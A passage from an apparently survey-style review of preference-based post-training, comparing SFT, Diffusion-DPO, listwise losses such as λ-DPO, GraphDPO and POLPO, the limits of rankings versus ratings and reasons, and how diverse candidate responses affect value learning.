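| SD1.5, Li and colleagues | PickScore | 20.66 | 21.24 | 21.06 |
| | ImageReward | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| SDXL, Xu and colleagues | PickScore | 21.87 | 21.48 | 22.26 |
| | ImageReward | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
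| SDXL, Li and colleagues | PickScore | 22.03 | 22.24 | 22.56 |
| | ImageReward | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Li and colleagues found that SFT beat Diffusion-DPO on the weaker model but lost to it on the stronger one. Each model's result held in all fifteen comparisons, which covered five automatic scores on three sets of prompts.

It is less certain whether SFT harms SDXL. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered four of five scores, while Li and colleagues found small gains on most of theirs. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that any amount of SFT made SDXL worse, and *SUDO* (2025) also found a clear decline. The SFT runs differed, and Xu and colleagues did not match the training budgets of the released models, so training length may explain some of the disagreement.

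The usual explanation, which Lu and colleagues attribute to Wallace and colleagues, is that the Pick-a-Pic images are better than SD1.5's but worse than SDXL's, so imitating the preferred images improves SD1.5's output and worsens SDXL's. Lu and colleagues recommend SFT before preference training for SD1.5 but not for SDXL.

For SD1.5, SFT may supply most of the total improvement. SFT raised the model's ImageReward from 0.07 to 0.64, and Xu and colleagues' pair-based method, starting from the SFT model, raised it to 0.81. SFT therefore accounts for 77% of the combined gain in ImageReward, and for 64% of the gain in PickScore. With Lu and colleagues' method, however, pairs supplied most of the gain. Their pair-based training raised the median PickScore from 20.72 to 21.76 without SFT, and to 21.89 with SFT first. SD1.5 may therefore learn much the same things from SFT and from pairs, so whichever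 comes first appears to contribute most.

SFT's clear win over Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5 is still surprising, since the pairs contain the same preferred images. SFT probably won in part because it can move the model further towards the better images, while Diffusion-DPO keeps it close to its reference. Li and colleagues instead argue that Diffusion-DPO resembles SFT, because both train the model to cover everything that people like. They propose a loss that concentrates on the most common preferences, and it had higher PickScores than both methods on every model and prompt set where they ran all three. But in their tables, SFT and Diffusion-DPO rank in opposite orders on the two base models, so the methods must differ in some important way.

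### Learning without paired images

Diffusion-KTO applies KTO to images, using a separate good or bad label for each one. On SD1.5, it performed about as well as SFT. Li and colleagues measured ImageReward scores of 0.53 for Diffusion-KTO and 0.50 for SFT, while Xu and colleagues measured 0.62 for Diffusion-KTO and 0.64 for SFT. The bad labels seem to have added little beyond what the model learned from the preferred images.

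Another option is to keep only the preferred image and contrast its real prompt with an altered one, as *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) does. This can teach the model to follow details such as "misty" more closely, but an altered prompt can't show which of two equally accurate images people find more attractive.

A few excellent images may also replace many ordinary preference labels. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) built only 512 pairs from professional photographs and got results on SD1.5 that were competitive with Diffusion-DPO. However, Diffusion-DPO is not a very demanding baseline on that model, because SFT on Pick-a-Pic's preferred images beats it.

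### Which part of the image made it win

A rater may prefer one picture of a robot to another because the number on its chest is legible, even though the background and pose also differ. Diffusion-DPO spreads the update from this comparison evenly over the whole image and all denoising steps. Xu and colleagues give more weight to places and steps where the reference model's errors on the two images differ most, and to regions that match words in the prompt.

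In blind comparisons, sixteen people preferred the SDXL version's images to Diffusion-DPO's 63% of the time. The evidence that the method put the weights in the right places is weaker. On SD1.5, PickScore was 21.54 with the proper weights, 21.38 with randomly shuffled weights and 21.24 with even weights. Shuffled weights therefore kept about half of the PickScore advantage over even weights, although they gave a lower ImageReward than even weights did. Each result comes from a single run.

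### Scoring every image for a prompt

Pick-a-Pic has about 14 pairs per prompt, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating each pair in isolation. Doing so steers the model away from an image that loses one noisy comparison, even if that image is among the best for its prompt. The pairwise loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two images' scores grows, so it sets no finite target for either score.

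Their method, Diffusion LAIR, gathers up to 30 images per prompt for SD1.5, or 10 for SDXL, and scores them all with PickScore. It turns the scores $r_i$ of $N$ images into weights that sum to zero:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac1N$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the top image. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

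where $s_i$ is the improvement in denoising over the reference model, as in Diffusion-DPO, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a target of $s_i^* = N w_i/(2\lambda)$ for each image. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and $\tau = \lambda = 1$, the targets are −0.36, −0.13 and 0.50. Going beyond a target raises the loss, so the method has no incentive to make the model ever worse at denoising a rejected image.

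Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on Parti-Prompts, a public set of 1,632 prompts, and on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions:

| Base model | Test | Before tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion LAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | ImageReward | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| SD1.5 | GenEval | 42.4 | 43.3 | 51.4 |
| SDXL | ImageReward | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
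| SDXL | GenEval | 55.1 | 57.2 | 59.2 |

LAIR's large lead on SD1.5 probably comes more from its different labels than from its longer lists. In a smaller test with 100 prompts, ImageReward was 0.72 with at most two images per prompt and 0.75 with up to 30. Diffusion-DPO was trained on people's choices, while LAIR was trained on PickScore's ratings. Lu and colleagues also got higher PickScores from their pair-based method when they replaced the human labels with PickScore's. Wang and colleagues did not compare LAIR with SFT on the preferred images, the stronger baseline for SD1.5.

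Most of the benefit came from knowing which image was best. When Wang and colleagues kept only the identity of the top image and treated the others as equally bad, ImageReward on SD1.5 was still 0.78. It fell to 0.58 when they kept the full order but replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones. The first variant still trains the model against the other images, so its result does not show that SFT on the top image would work as well.

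Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on its reward model. When they added random noise to the training scores, the ImageReward score fell only from 0.81 to 0.70 at the higher of two noise levels. But random errors partly cancel out over many images, while a consistent bias, such as a tendency to score saturated colours too highly, would not. The evaluation relied on automatic scores, so it could miss a bias that the reward models share.

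### How far the text results carry over

As with text, pairs can help a model that is probably already better than the preferred examples. Li and colleagues applied DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is newer than the generators behind Pick-a-Pic, and its ImageReward score rose from 0.98 to 1.22. Simple imitation of older models' images is unlikely to explain that gain, and SDXL's improvement under Diffusion-DPO supports the same conclusion. Both are less strict tests than the text experiments with weak-over-weaker pairs, because people chose the preferred images and some may have been better than the model's own.

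Training on images the model newly generates also looks promising. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that self-play beat both SFT and Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5. The scores cover only the best of five images for each prompt, so they are weaker evidence about the typical image. Hu and colleagues have the model generate new pairs, which a judge then labels, and report better results than Diffusion-DPO. Their method changes both the source of the images and the loss, so the comparison does not show how much the new images contribute.

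Pick-a-Pic cannot show whether the quality of the preferred or the rejected image matters more, because both come from the same few generators. *SUDO* provides limited evidence about the rejected image. It needs only the data that SFT uses, and it creates rejected images by degrading the preferred ones. The full method outperformed SFT on both base models, but two severe forms of degradation did worse than SFT.

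## What do rankings, ratings and reasons add to a choice between two?

In the image experiments with long candidate lists, most of the benefit came from knowing which image was best. But a rater who has read several responses can also rank them, rate each one, or explain the choice. Developers of text models have tried to use all of this information.

### The probability of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best candidate, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is its utility. If the ranking runs from $y_1$ at the top to $y_K$ at the bottom, its probability is

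$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{u(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u(x,y_j)}}$$

In the toy case, where C, B and A have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, a rater puts C first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. The rater then picks B over A with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The ranking C, B, A therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the reverse ranking has probability 0.02.

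The six comparisons in a ranking of four responses give less information than six separate judgments, because some of them follow from the others. If C is above B and B is above A, C must be above A. Six separate yes-or-no judgments can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of them form a ranking. But the rater reads only four responses, instead of the twelve in six separate pairs.

Like pairs, rankings don't put utilities on an absolute scale. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Three excellent responses and three useless ones can therefore produce the same rankings, so a developer can't tell from rank alone whether the top response is good enough to imitate.

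### Training on the whole list

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, extend DPO to a full set of candidates. Their method, λ-DPO, turns the implicit rewards $\hat r_\theta$ of the $N$ candidates into shares that sum to one, then trains the shares to match a target $p^*$:

$$P_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^*(y_i\mid x)\,\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

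The push on each response is its target share minus its current share. In the toy case, a natural target is the chance that a rater puts each response first, which is 0.67 for C, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for A. All three shares start at 0.33, so training at first pushes C up and the other two down, A more than B. Training stops when the implicit rewards are one point apart, as the utilities are. This loss sets a finite target for every gap between rewards, unlike DPO on a pair with a single recorded choice.

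The training data came from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. λ-DPO makes one target for each quality and averages them with weights λ. On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO averaged 43.7 on six benchmarks. λ-DPO averaged between 45.5 and 45.8 when it used a single quality, and 46.2 when it weighted the qualities equally. Most of the gain therefore came from the graded lists rather than from mixing the qualities.

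Sun and colleagues also say that users can change λ after training to get a different trade-off. Their formulas do not support this, because the policy receives only the prompt, not λ. Training with random weights therefore has the same average loss as training with the average weights.

Ties are a problem for methods that need a strict order. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, five right and three wrong. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 contain a right and a wrong answer, and the other 13 are ties. A strict ranking has to order the ties arbitrarily, so the model learns to prefer some right answers to others for no reason. GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Pairs*, compares each response only with those that are strictly worse:

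$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i} + \sum_{j\,\text{worse than}\,i} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

On GSM8K, it scored 3.6 points more than PRO, a method that uses strict rankings.

Even automated tests cannot rank some responses. Suppose program P passes tests 1 and 2, Q passes only test 3, and R passes only test 1. P is better than R, since it passes everything R passes and more. Whether P is better than Q depends on how much each test matters. Yamashita and colleagues train only on the comparisons that the test results determine. Their method, POLPO, adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the rankings that agree with those comparisons (here P-Q-R, P-R-Q and Q-P-R) and maximises the total. In this example the sum reduces to DPO on P and R, and Q has no effect. POLPO and DPO differ when several comparisons overlap.

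Counting passed tests would avoid the need for partial rankings, but it can hide a persistent fault. In one experiment, a program had to label the numbers from 1 to 60, using "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The only multiple of both is 33. After about 150,000 sampled programs, a policy trained with GRPO to maximise the share of tests passed was passing 98% on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99% for a policy trained with POLPO.

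The measured gains over DPO vary widely:

| Method | Model | Test | DPO | Whole-list method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-DPO | Llama-3.2-1B | Average of six benchmarks | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| λ-DPO | Llama-3-8B | Average of six benchmarks | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| λ-DPO | Qwen2-7B | Average of six benchmarks | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| GraphDPO | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K (school maths) | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| GraphDPO | Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 (competition maths) | 82.7 | 87.4 |
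| GraphDPO | Qwen3-4B | APPS (programming) | 68.4 | 72.9 |
| POLPO | Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP (short programs) | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| POLPO | Qwen3-4B | MBPP (short programs) | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| POLPO | Qwen3-4B | IFM5 (following several instructions) | 61.0 | 61.3 |

About four-fifths of λ-DPO's gain on Llama-3-8B comes from two of the six benchmarks, a set of school science questions and a 273-question test of what pronouns refer to. The model's general knowledge score fell slightly.

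The GraphDPO comparison favours the new method, because the DPO runs used only the best and worst of the eight answers. With two answers per problem, where its loss is the same as DPO's, GraphDPO scored 88.8 on GSM8K. It scored 92.0 with four answers and 92.4 with eight. The maths answers were marked only right or wrong, so longer rankings cannot explain these gains. Even on APPS, where a program can pass some tests and fail others, fewer than one prompt in five produced three or more levels of quality.

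Yamashita and colleagues used a stronger baseline, training DPO on every pair in which one response passed all the checks the other passed and at least one more. GraphDPO did about as well as this baseline on most of their tests and clearly worse on some. Much of the benefit of a long list may therefore come from using all the pairs in it, which ordinary DPO can also do. POLPO still beat the stronger baseline, though in one test the margin was only 0.3 points. A model trained with POLPO also learns nothing from a group in which no response is clearly better than another.

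All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their training signals came from programs or GPT-4's ratings. None shows how well the losses work with rankings from people who make mistakes and disagree.

### When the order is not enough

A perfectly accurate ranking may still leave out information a developer needs. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best it could be.

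The argument assumes that a model has already learned a fixed set of strategies for answering, and that tuning only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. There are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. For every prompt, a rater correctly ranks the strategies' responses. The developer wants the highest average utility.

The following numbers illustrate the problem. A model faces two easy questions and a hard one but cannot tell which is which, so it must choose one strategy for all three. It can answer directly, use a specialist method that suits only hard questions, or work carefully and check each step. The careful strategy has different utilities in the two cases:

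| Strategy | Easy question 1 | Easy question 2 | Hard question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful, case 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Careful, case 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The careful strategy comes second on every question in both cases, so the rankings are identical. But it is the best choice in case 1 and the worst in case 2. No training method can distinguish the cases using rankings alone, no matter how many rankings it uses.

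In this setting, according to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each strategy one point for every rival it beats on each question. The direct strategy gets 4 points, the careful one 3 and the specialist one 2, so RLHF would choose the direct strategy in both cases. In case 1 this choice loses only 0.3 out of 2.3, but the possible loss grows with the number of strategies, $m$. For any starting model and any training method, there are utilities for which the best achievable average exceeds the achieved one by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. This is a worst-case result, and it does not establish how often real preferences come close to that case.

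Noisy raters can reveal more than perfect ones, because how often they choose an answer can show how much better it is. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the direct answer to the careful one on an easy question 52% of the time in case 1 and 71% in case 2. On the hard question, they prefer the careful answer 62% of the time in case 1 and 52% in case 2. With enough choices, a developer could estimate the gaps between the answers and pick the right strategy in both cases.

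Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because nobody can verify that the noise in people's choices reflects the strength of their preferences in this way. In the example of the slightly cheaper coffee, it does not. The method also fails under a different formula for the noise. Suppose a response with utility $u_1$ beats one with utility $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Multiplying both utilities by ten then leaves this probability unchanged, so an important question looks the same as a trivial one. The shortfall can then be of order $m$, even larger than with perfect raters.

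The practical worry is about backtracking, in which a reasoning model questions its work and tries another approach. Like the careful strategy in case 1, backtracking wastes time on easy problems but can help solve hard ones. Zhao and colleagues paired two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning and maths questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of pairs.

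That result shows that backtracking counts against a response on style, at least with one model as the judge. It does not show that a full preference dataset would suppress backtracking, because the test left out every pair in which backtracking led to a right answer and the direct approach led to a wrong one.

### Ratings, ties and strength

Ratings would show which case applied in the example. If a rater gave the careful answers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it would be case 1. Developers may not need many ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that combines rankings with a few ratings and keeps the loss within a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The number of ratings it needs grows with the square of the logarithm of $m$, so going from 10 strategies to 100 only quadruples it. Raters could also just flag especially poor responses or say how much better the winner is.

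The theorem assumes that ratings measure utility accurately, but raters may apply different standards, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Suppose two raters use a seven-point scale. The strict one would give A a 3 and B a 5, and the lenient one would give A a 5 and B a 7. If the strict rater sees only B and the lenient one only A, both responses get a 5, and the two-point difference that both raters see disappears. A developer could subtract each rater's average score, but then a rater who happened to see mostly bad responses would look the same as a strict one. Raters' standards may also drift over a long day. Zhao and colleagues describe the design and calibration of such ratings as an open question.

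It takes less effort to let raters call a tie unless one response is clearly better. Suppose raters in the example call a tie whenever the gap is below 0.3. In case 1, the careful answer ties with the direct one on both easy questions and wins on the hard one. In case 2, the direct answer wins on both easy questions and ties on the hard one. Allowing ties therefore identifies the right strategy in both cases, although Zhao and colleagues expect this approach to work only where a coarse idea of success is enough.

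Published pipelines have discarded much of this information. Chalkidis quotes a 2022 account from Anthropic, whose raters could say how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic excluded ties and the weakest preferences, then weighted the remaining comparisons equally. For InstructGPT, OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties, but Chalkidis understands the training description to mean that OpenAI dropped those ties when it formed pairs.

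Dropping weak preferences preserves a little information about strength, because every remaining comparison has a fairly large gap. In the example, it would leave only the careful strategy's clear win in case 1 and the direct strategy's clear wins in case 2. But dropping ties can make preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 40 call it a tie, 36 prefer B and 24 prefer A. Without the ties, B wins 60% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a utility gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win for A and half for B gives B 56% and a gap of 0.24.

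### Reasons behind a choice

A rater may prefer a response because it is shorter, kinder or more accurate, but the recorded choice doesn't include the reason. Suppose every preferred response in a dataset is both shorter and more accurate than the rejected one. A reward model could fit the data perfectly by rewarding only accuracy, only brevity, or any mix of the two. These reward models would give different scores to a short, inaccurate response from the tuned model. A note that a rater chose a response for its accuracy would help identify which reward model matches the rater's preferences, while more pairs of the same kind would not.

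Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to recover such reasons from 18,319 existing choices on the Arena comparison site. They asked GPT-4o why each person had probably preferred the winner, then grouped the 4,469 different reasons it gave into categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the choices, and these covered more than 89% of the reasons.

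Clarity was a reason for 48% of the choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. Thoroughness and conciseness often conflict, so a reward model that learned only the average preference for length would serve some users badly. Reasons also varied by topic. Humour mattered in questions about the arts but hardly at all in questions about computing.

These figures describe GPT-4o's explanations, not people's own. The 21 categories cover most of the labels it produced, which is a weaker result than the paper's claim to capture most of the variation between individuals. GPT-4o also knew which response had won, so it could have found a plausible reason even for a random click. As a check, 50 people saw some of the same pairs and selected from a list of possible reasons. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time, but they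 were also explaining somebody else's choice.

The labels are useful for training even if some are wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues ran DPO separately on the choices in each category, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the "concise" choices shortened responses by 60%, but the models improved significantly on only about 40% of the categories. The researchers suggest that this kind of light tuning suits style better than accuracy, and that some categories had too few examples.

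Reasons can also help keep the most popular feature from crowding out the others when a model is tuned repeatedly. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), Kim, Yoon and colleagues try to keep the original mix of reasons. GPT-4o labels 10,000 preference pairs with features such as clarity, conciseness and harmlessness. A small classifier then assigns features to new prompts, and the assignments are adjusted so that each feature stays as common as it was in the original data. GPT-4o turns the features into written instructions, which the model follows when writing new responses for DPO.

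They ran four rounds with a Mistral model of 7 billion parameters. SPA is the same online method without the features, and iterative DPO uses a separate reward model as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench (0 to 10) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.6 | 6.34 | 901 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.1 | 6.53 | 1,709 |
| SPA | 14.2 | 6.56 | 2,412 |
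| With preserved features | 15.2 | 6.88 | 1,187 |

The win rate was only one point higher than SPA's, but the responses were half as long. The adjustment seems to matter, since the method scored 12.5 on AlpacaEval 2 without it and 11.6 when the features were random. During training, the model also got better at ranking pairs by harmlessness and honesty, while the two other online methods got worse. But the method can preserve only features on its fixed list, and GPT-4o's mistakes in naming them carry over into the training data.

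The written instructions in this method describe a guess about the rater's reasons. Raters' own explanations, which the Community Alignment dataset includes, would avoid the guesswork. A comment such as "the second answer is friendlier, but the date is wrong" records a strength and a fault in the same response, which a ranking cannot do. A developer could give such comments to a reward model along with the choice, or have a language model correct the response and train on the result. Raters can also show what they mean by editing. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 interface let them rewrite one of the model's responses, and their changes show which words they objected to. But explaining or editing takes longer than clicking, and people do not always know why they prefer something.

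These signals differ in what they reveal and what they demand of raters:

| Signal | What it reveals | What it costs | What it still hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response alone | A response that somebody picked | Little storage, once the rater has chosen | What it beat, and by how much |
| Choice between two | Which response this rater prefers | Reading two responses | Strength, unless the noise in many choices reveals it |
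| Ranking of four | The order of all four | Reading and sorting four responses | The size of the gaps, and whether even the best is good |
| Ties and "much better" labels | Roughly how large a gap is | An extra decision for each comparison | Where each rater draws the line |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a response met one user's standard | One click | The standard, and the order of the approved responses |
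| Numerical rating | How good a response is, and the gaps between responses | Training raters to use a common scale | Differences in how raters use the scale |
| Several automatic checks | Which requirements a response meets | Writing a reliable check for each requirement | How to trade requirements off, and anything no program can check |
| Reason inferred by a model | A likely feature behind the choice | One model query for each choice | Whether it was the rater's reason |
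| Reason in the rater's own words | What the rater noticed, including faults in the winner | Writing time, and a way to train on free text | How much each reason counted, and reasons the rater was unaware of |

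## How different must the candidates be?

Rankings, ratings and written reasons all concern the responses that a rater saw. If those responses do not differ in some quality, the rater's choice cannot depend on it, and no training method can recover a preference about it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model offers only secular replies, a religious rater still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The choice is then about warmth or length, and religious and non-religious raters may choose the same reply.

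Statisticians call the amount that data can reveal about an unknown number its Fisher information. Suppose a response's utility is a weighted sum of features such as warmth and religious content, and the developer wants to learn the weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information in a set of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$$

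Here $d_i$ lists the differences between the two candidates' features in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the first candidate wins. If both candidates have the same religious content, the entry of $d_i$ for that feature is zero, so the comparison gives no information about the weight on religious content, however many raters answer.

Very large differences also make a comparison less informative, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ shrinks as the result becomes certain. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about either player's ability. For one feature with a weight of 1, the information is 0.20 when the candidates differ by one unit. It peaks at 0.44 when they differ by 2.4 units, where the better candidate wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 at six units.

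### What people choose and what models write

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether ordinary candidates differ enough to reveal people's values. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the international World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and diversity.

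The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", with four replies to each. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, either traditional to secular-rational or survival to self-expression, and one was balanced. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression reply counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices.

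Most scores were near the middle, but every country had many people in each of the four combinations of values. The countries were similar, and the variation was mainly within them. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge each answer's position relative to the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models' answers scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the answers leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

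The models' English responses matched 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% do not necessarily dislike what models write. Americans picked the default Llama reply 61% of the time, and Indians 35%. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression option and would have given that side two entries. When the default is included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, but many stay on the survival side, and the balance between traditional and secular-rational values remains.

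Excluding the default also makes individual scores noisy. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an average American's scores would rest on five or six choices, about three per dimension. Someone who chose at random could easily land near either end. Each model's score averages many more prompts, which would make the models look more alike than people even if both were equally varied. The make-up of the candidate sets is better evidence because it does not depend on these averages.

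### Negatively correlated sampling

On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four independently written responses contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival response. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 15% would mean that about one response in 25 was traditional. A developer would then need about 23 independent responses to include a traditional one 60% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

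Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with only four responses by having one model write them together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it is less likely to produce the same kind twice. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It also raised the coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction did not name any values.

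Their examples show the change on an ordinary request, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o was asked four separate times, it agreed to chat each time and asked what was on the user's mind. When it was asked for four responses together, it offered company in one, suggested talking through the task in another, proposed just five minutes of work in a third, and defended slowing down in the last. The model could already write all four kinds of response but rarely did so by default.

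### Training on varied candidates

To test whether the extra variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues used three sets of candidate responses to the same prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations focused on values. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses in the first set independently of each other. The second set contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and Llama wrote the third using negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values, and the rest served as the rejected responses.

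They then steered two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. Prompting showed the model ten preferred responses without training it. DPO and GRPO each started from the SFT model. The same judge compared the results with the original model, so 50% means no change. These win rates are averages over the four values and both models:

| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
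|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| SFT | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| SFT, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

No method changed the models much when the candidates were ordinary, even when those candidates came from 21 different models. With varied candidates, the fine-tuned models mostly won between 70% and 90% of comparisons for three of the values. Secular-rational values were harder to teach, with win rates between 55% and 70%.

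Adding DPO after SFT raised the win rate by only 3 or 4 points when the candidates were alike, but by 12 points when they varied. Rejected responses therefore add little if they express the same values as the preferred one. SFT on varied candidates also did better (69%) than DPO on ordinary ones (58%), so a developer who wanted to teach these values would have gained more from varying the candidates than from adding rejected responses.

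Varied candidates improve SFT because they give the judge meaningfully different responses to choose from. They also include responses that the model would seldom write unprompted, so some of the gain comes from changing the pool of candidates.

The GRPO comparison is less well controlled than the others. Some models collapsed during training, with a few answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers set the KL penalty separately for each run. The penalty was often at least four times as strong in runs with ordinary candidates, which would itself have limited how much those models learned.

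Another concern is that the same judge chose the training responses and evaluated the results. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 78% about survival and self-expression. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether training can learn the judge's preferences at all, even if the judge is sometimes wrong about values. This is a good defence of the finding that training failed with ordinary candidates, but the success with varied ones may partly reflect surface cues. When they prompted the 8B model with secular-rational examples from the varied set and asked it about organic food, its answer included the self-description "a critical thinker". A judge might reward that label whatever else the answer contained. The win rates also measure only how well answers fit a value, not whether the answers stayed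 useful.

Two dimensions cannot represent everything people disagree about. They are enough to show that ordinary candidates miss something important, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are weaker evidence for negatively correlated sampling as a general solution.

The researchers also used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Most of the choices (66%) are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows where they disagree. The first turn of each conversation offers three varied responses and a default one, and later turns offer four varied ones. The instruction for this dataset also forbids openings such as "From Y perspective", which should make models less likely to announce their values. The training experiment used PRISM prompts and an AI judge,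 so it does not show how well models learn from these human choices.

### Differences that distract

Candidates can also differ too much in ways that do not matter. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each pair by how much of the difference between its two responses is useful:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{\Delta e+\Delta p+1}$$

The numerator grows with $\Delta r$, the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores. In the denominator, $\Delta e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $\Delta p$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high score means the responses are similar except in quality.

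They tuned small chat models by DPO on several kinds of pairs. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Llama 3.2 1B had a win rate of 14.2% before tuning and 22.8% after training on pairs of its own responses. When each pair instead had one response from a Gemma model and one from a Mistral model, the win rate was 20.0% if a reward model chose the better response, but only 10.3% if the Gemma response was always preferred. The model in this last case also picked up stylistic habits, such as Gemma's more frequent use of emojis.

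This advice seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who want candidates to be less alike, but both want candidates to differ in the quality the developer hopes to learn about. Huang and Goyal can measure that quality because they already have a reward model for it. If the reward model gives religious and secular condolences the same score, DCRM treats the difference between them as noise and favours pairs without it. The measure therefore suits a developer who knows what counts as better, but could mislead one trying to learn what different users want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) keeps the general quality of each pair equal and varies only how well the responses fit a particular user. Leading reward models have difficulty distinguishing the responses in these pairs.

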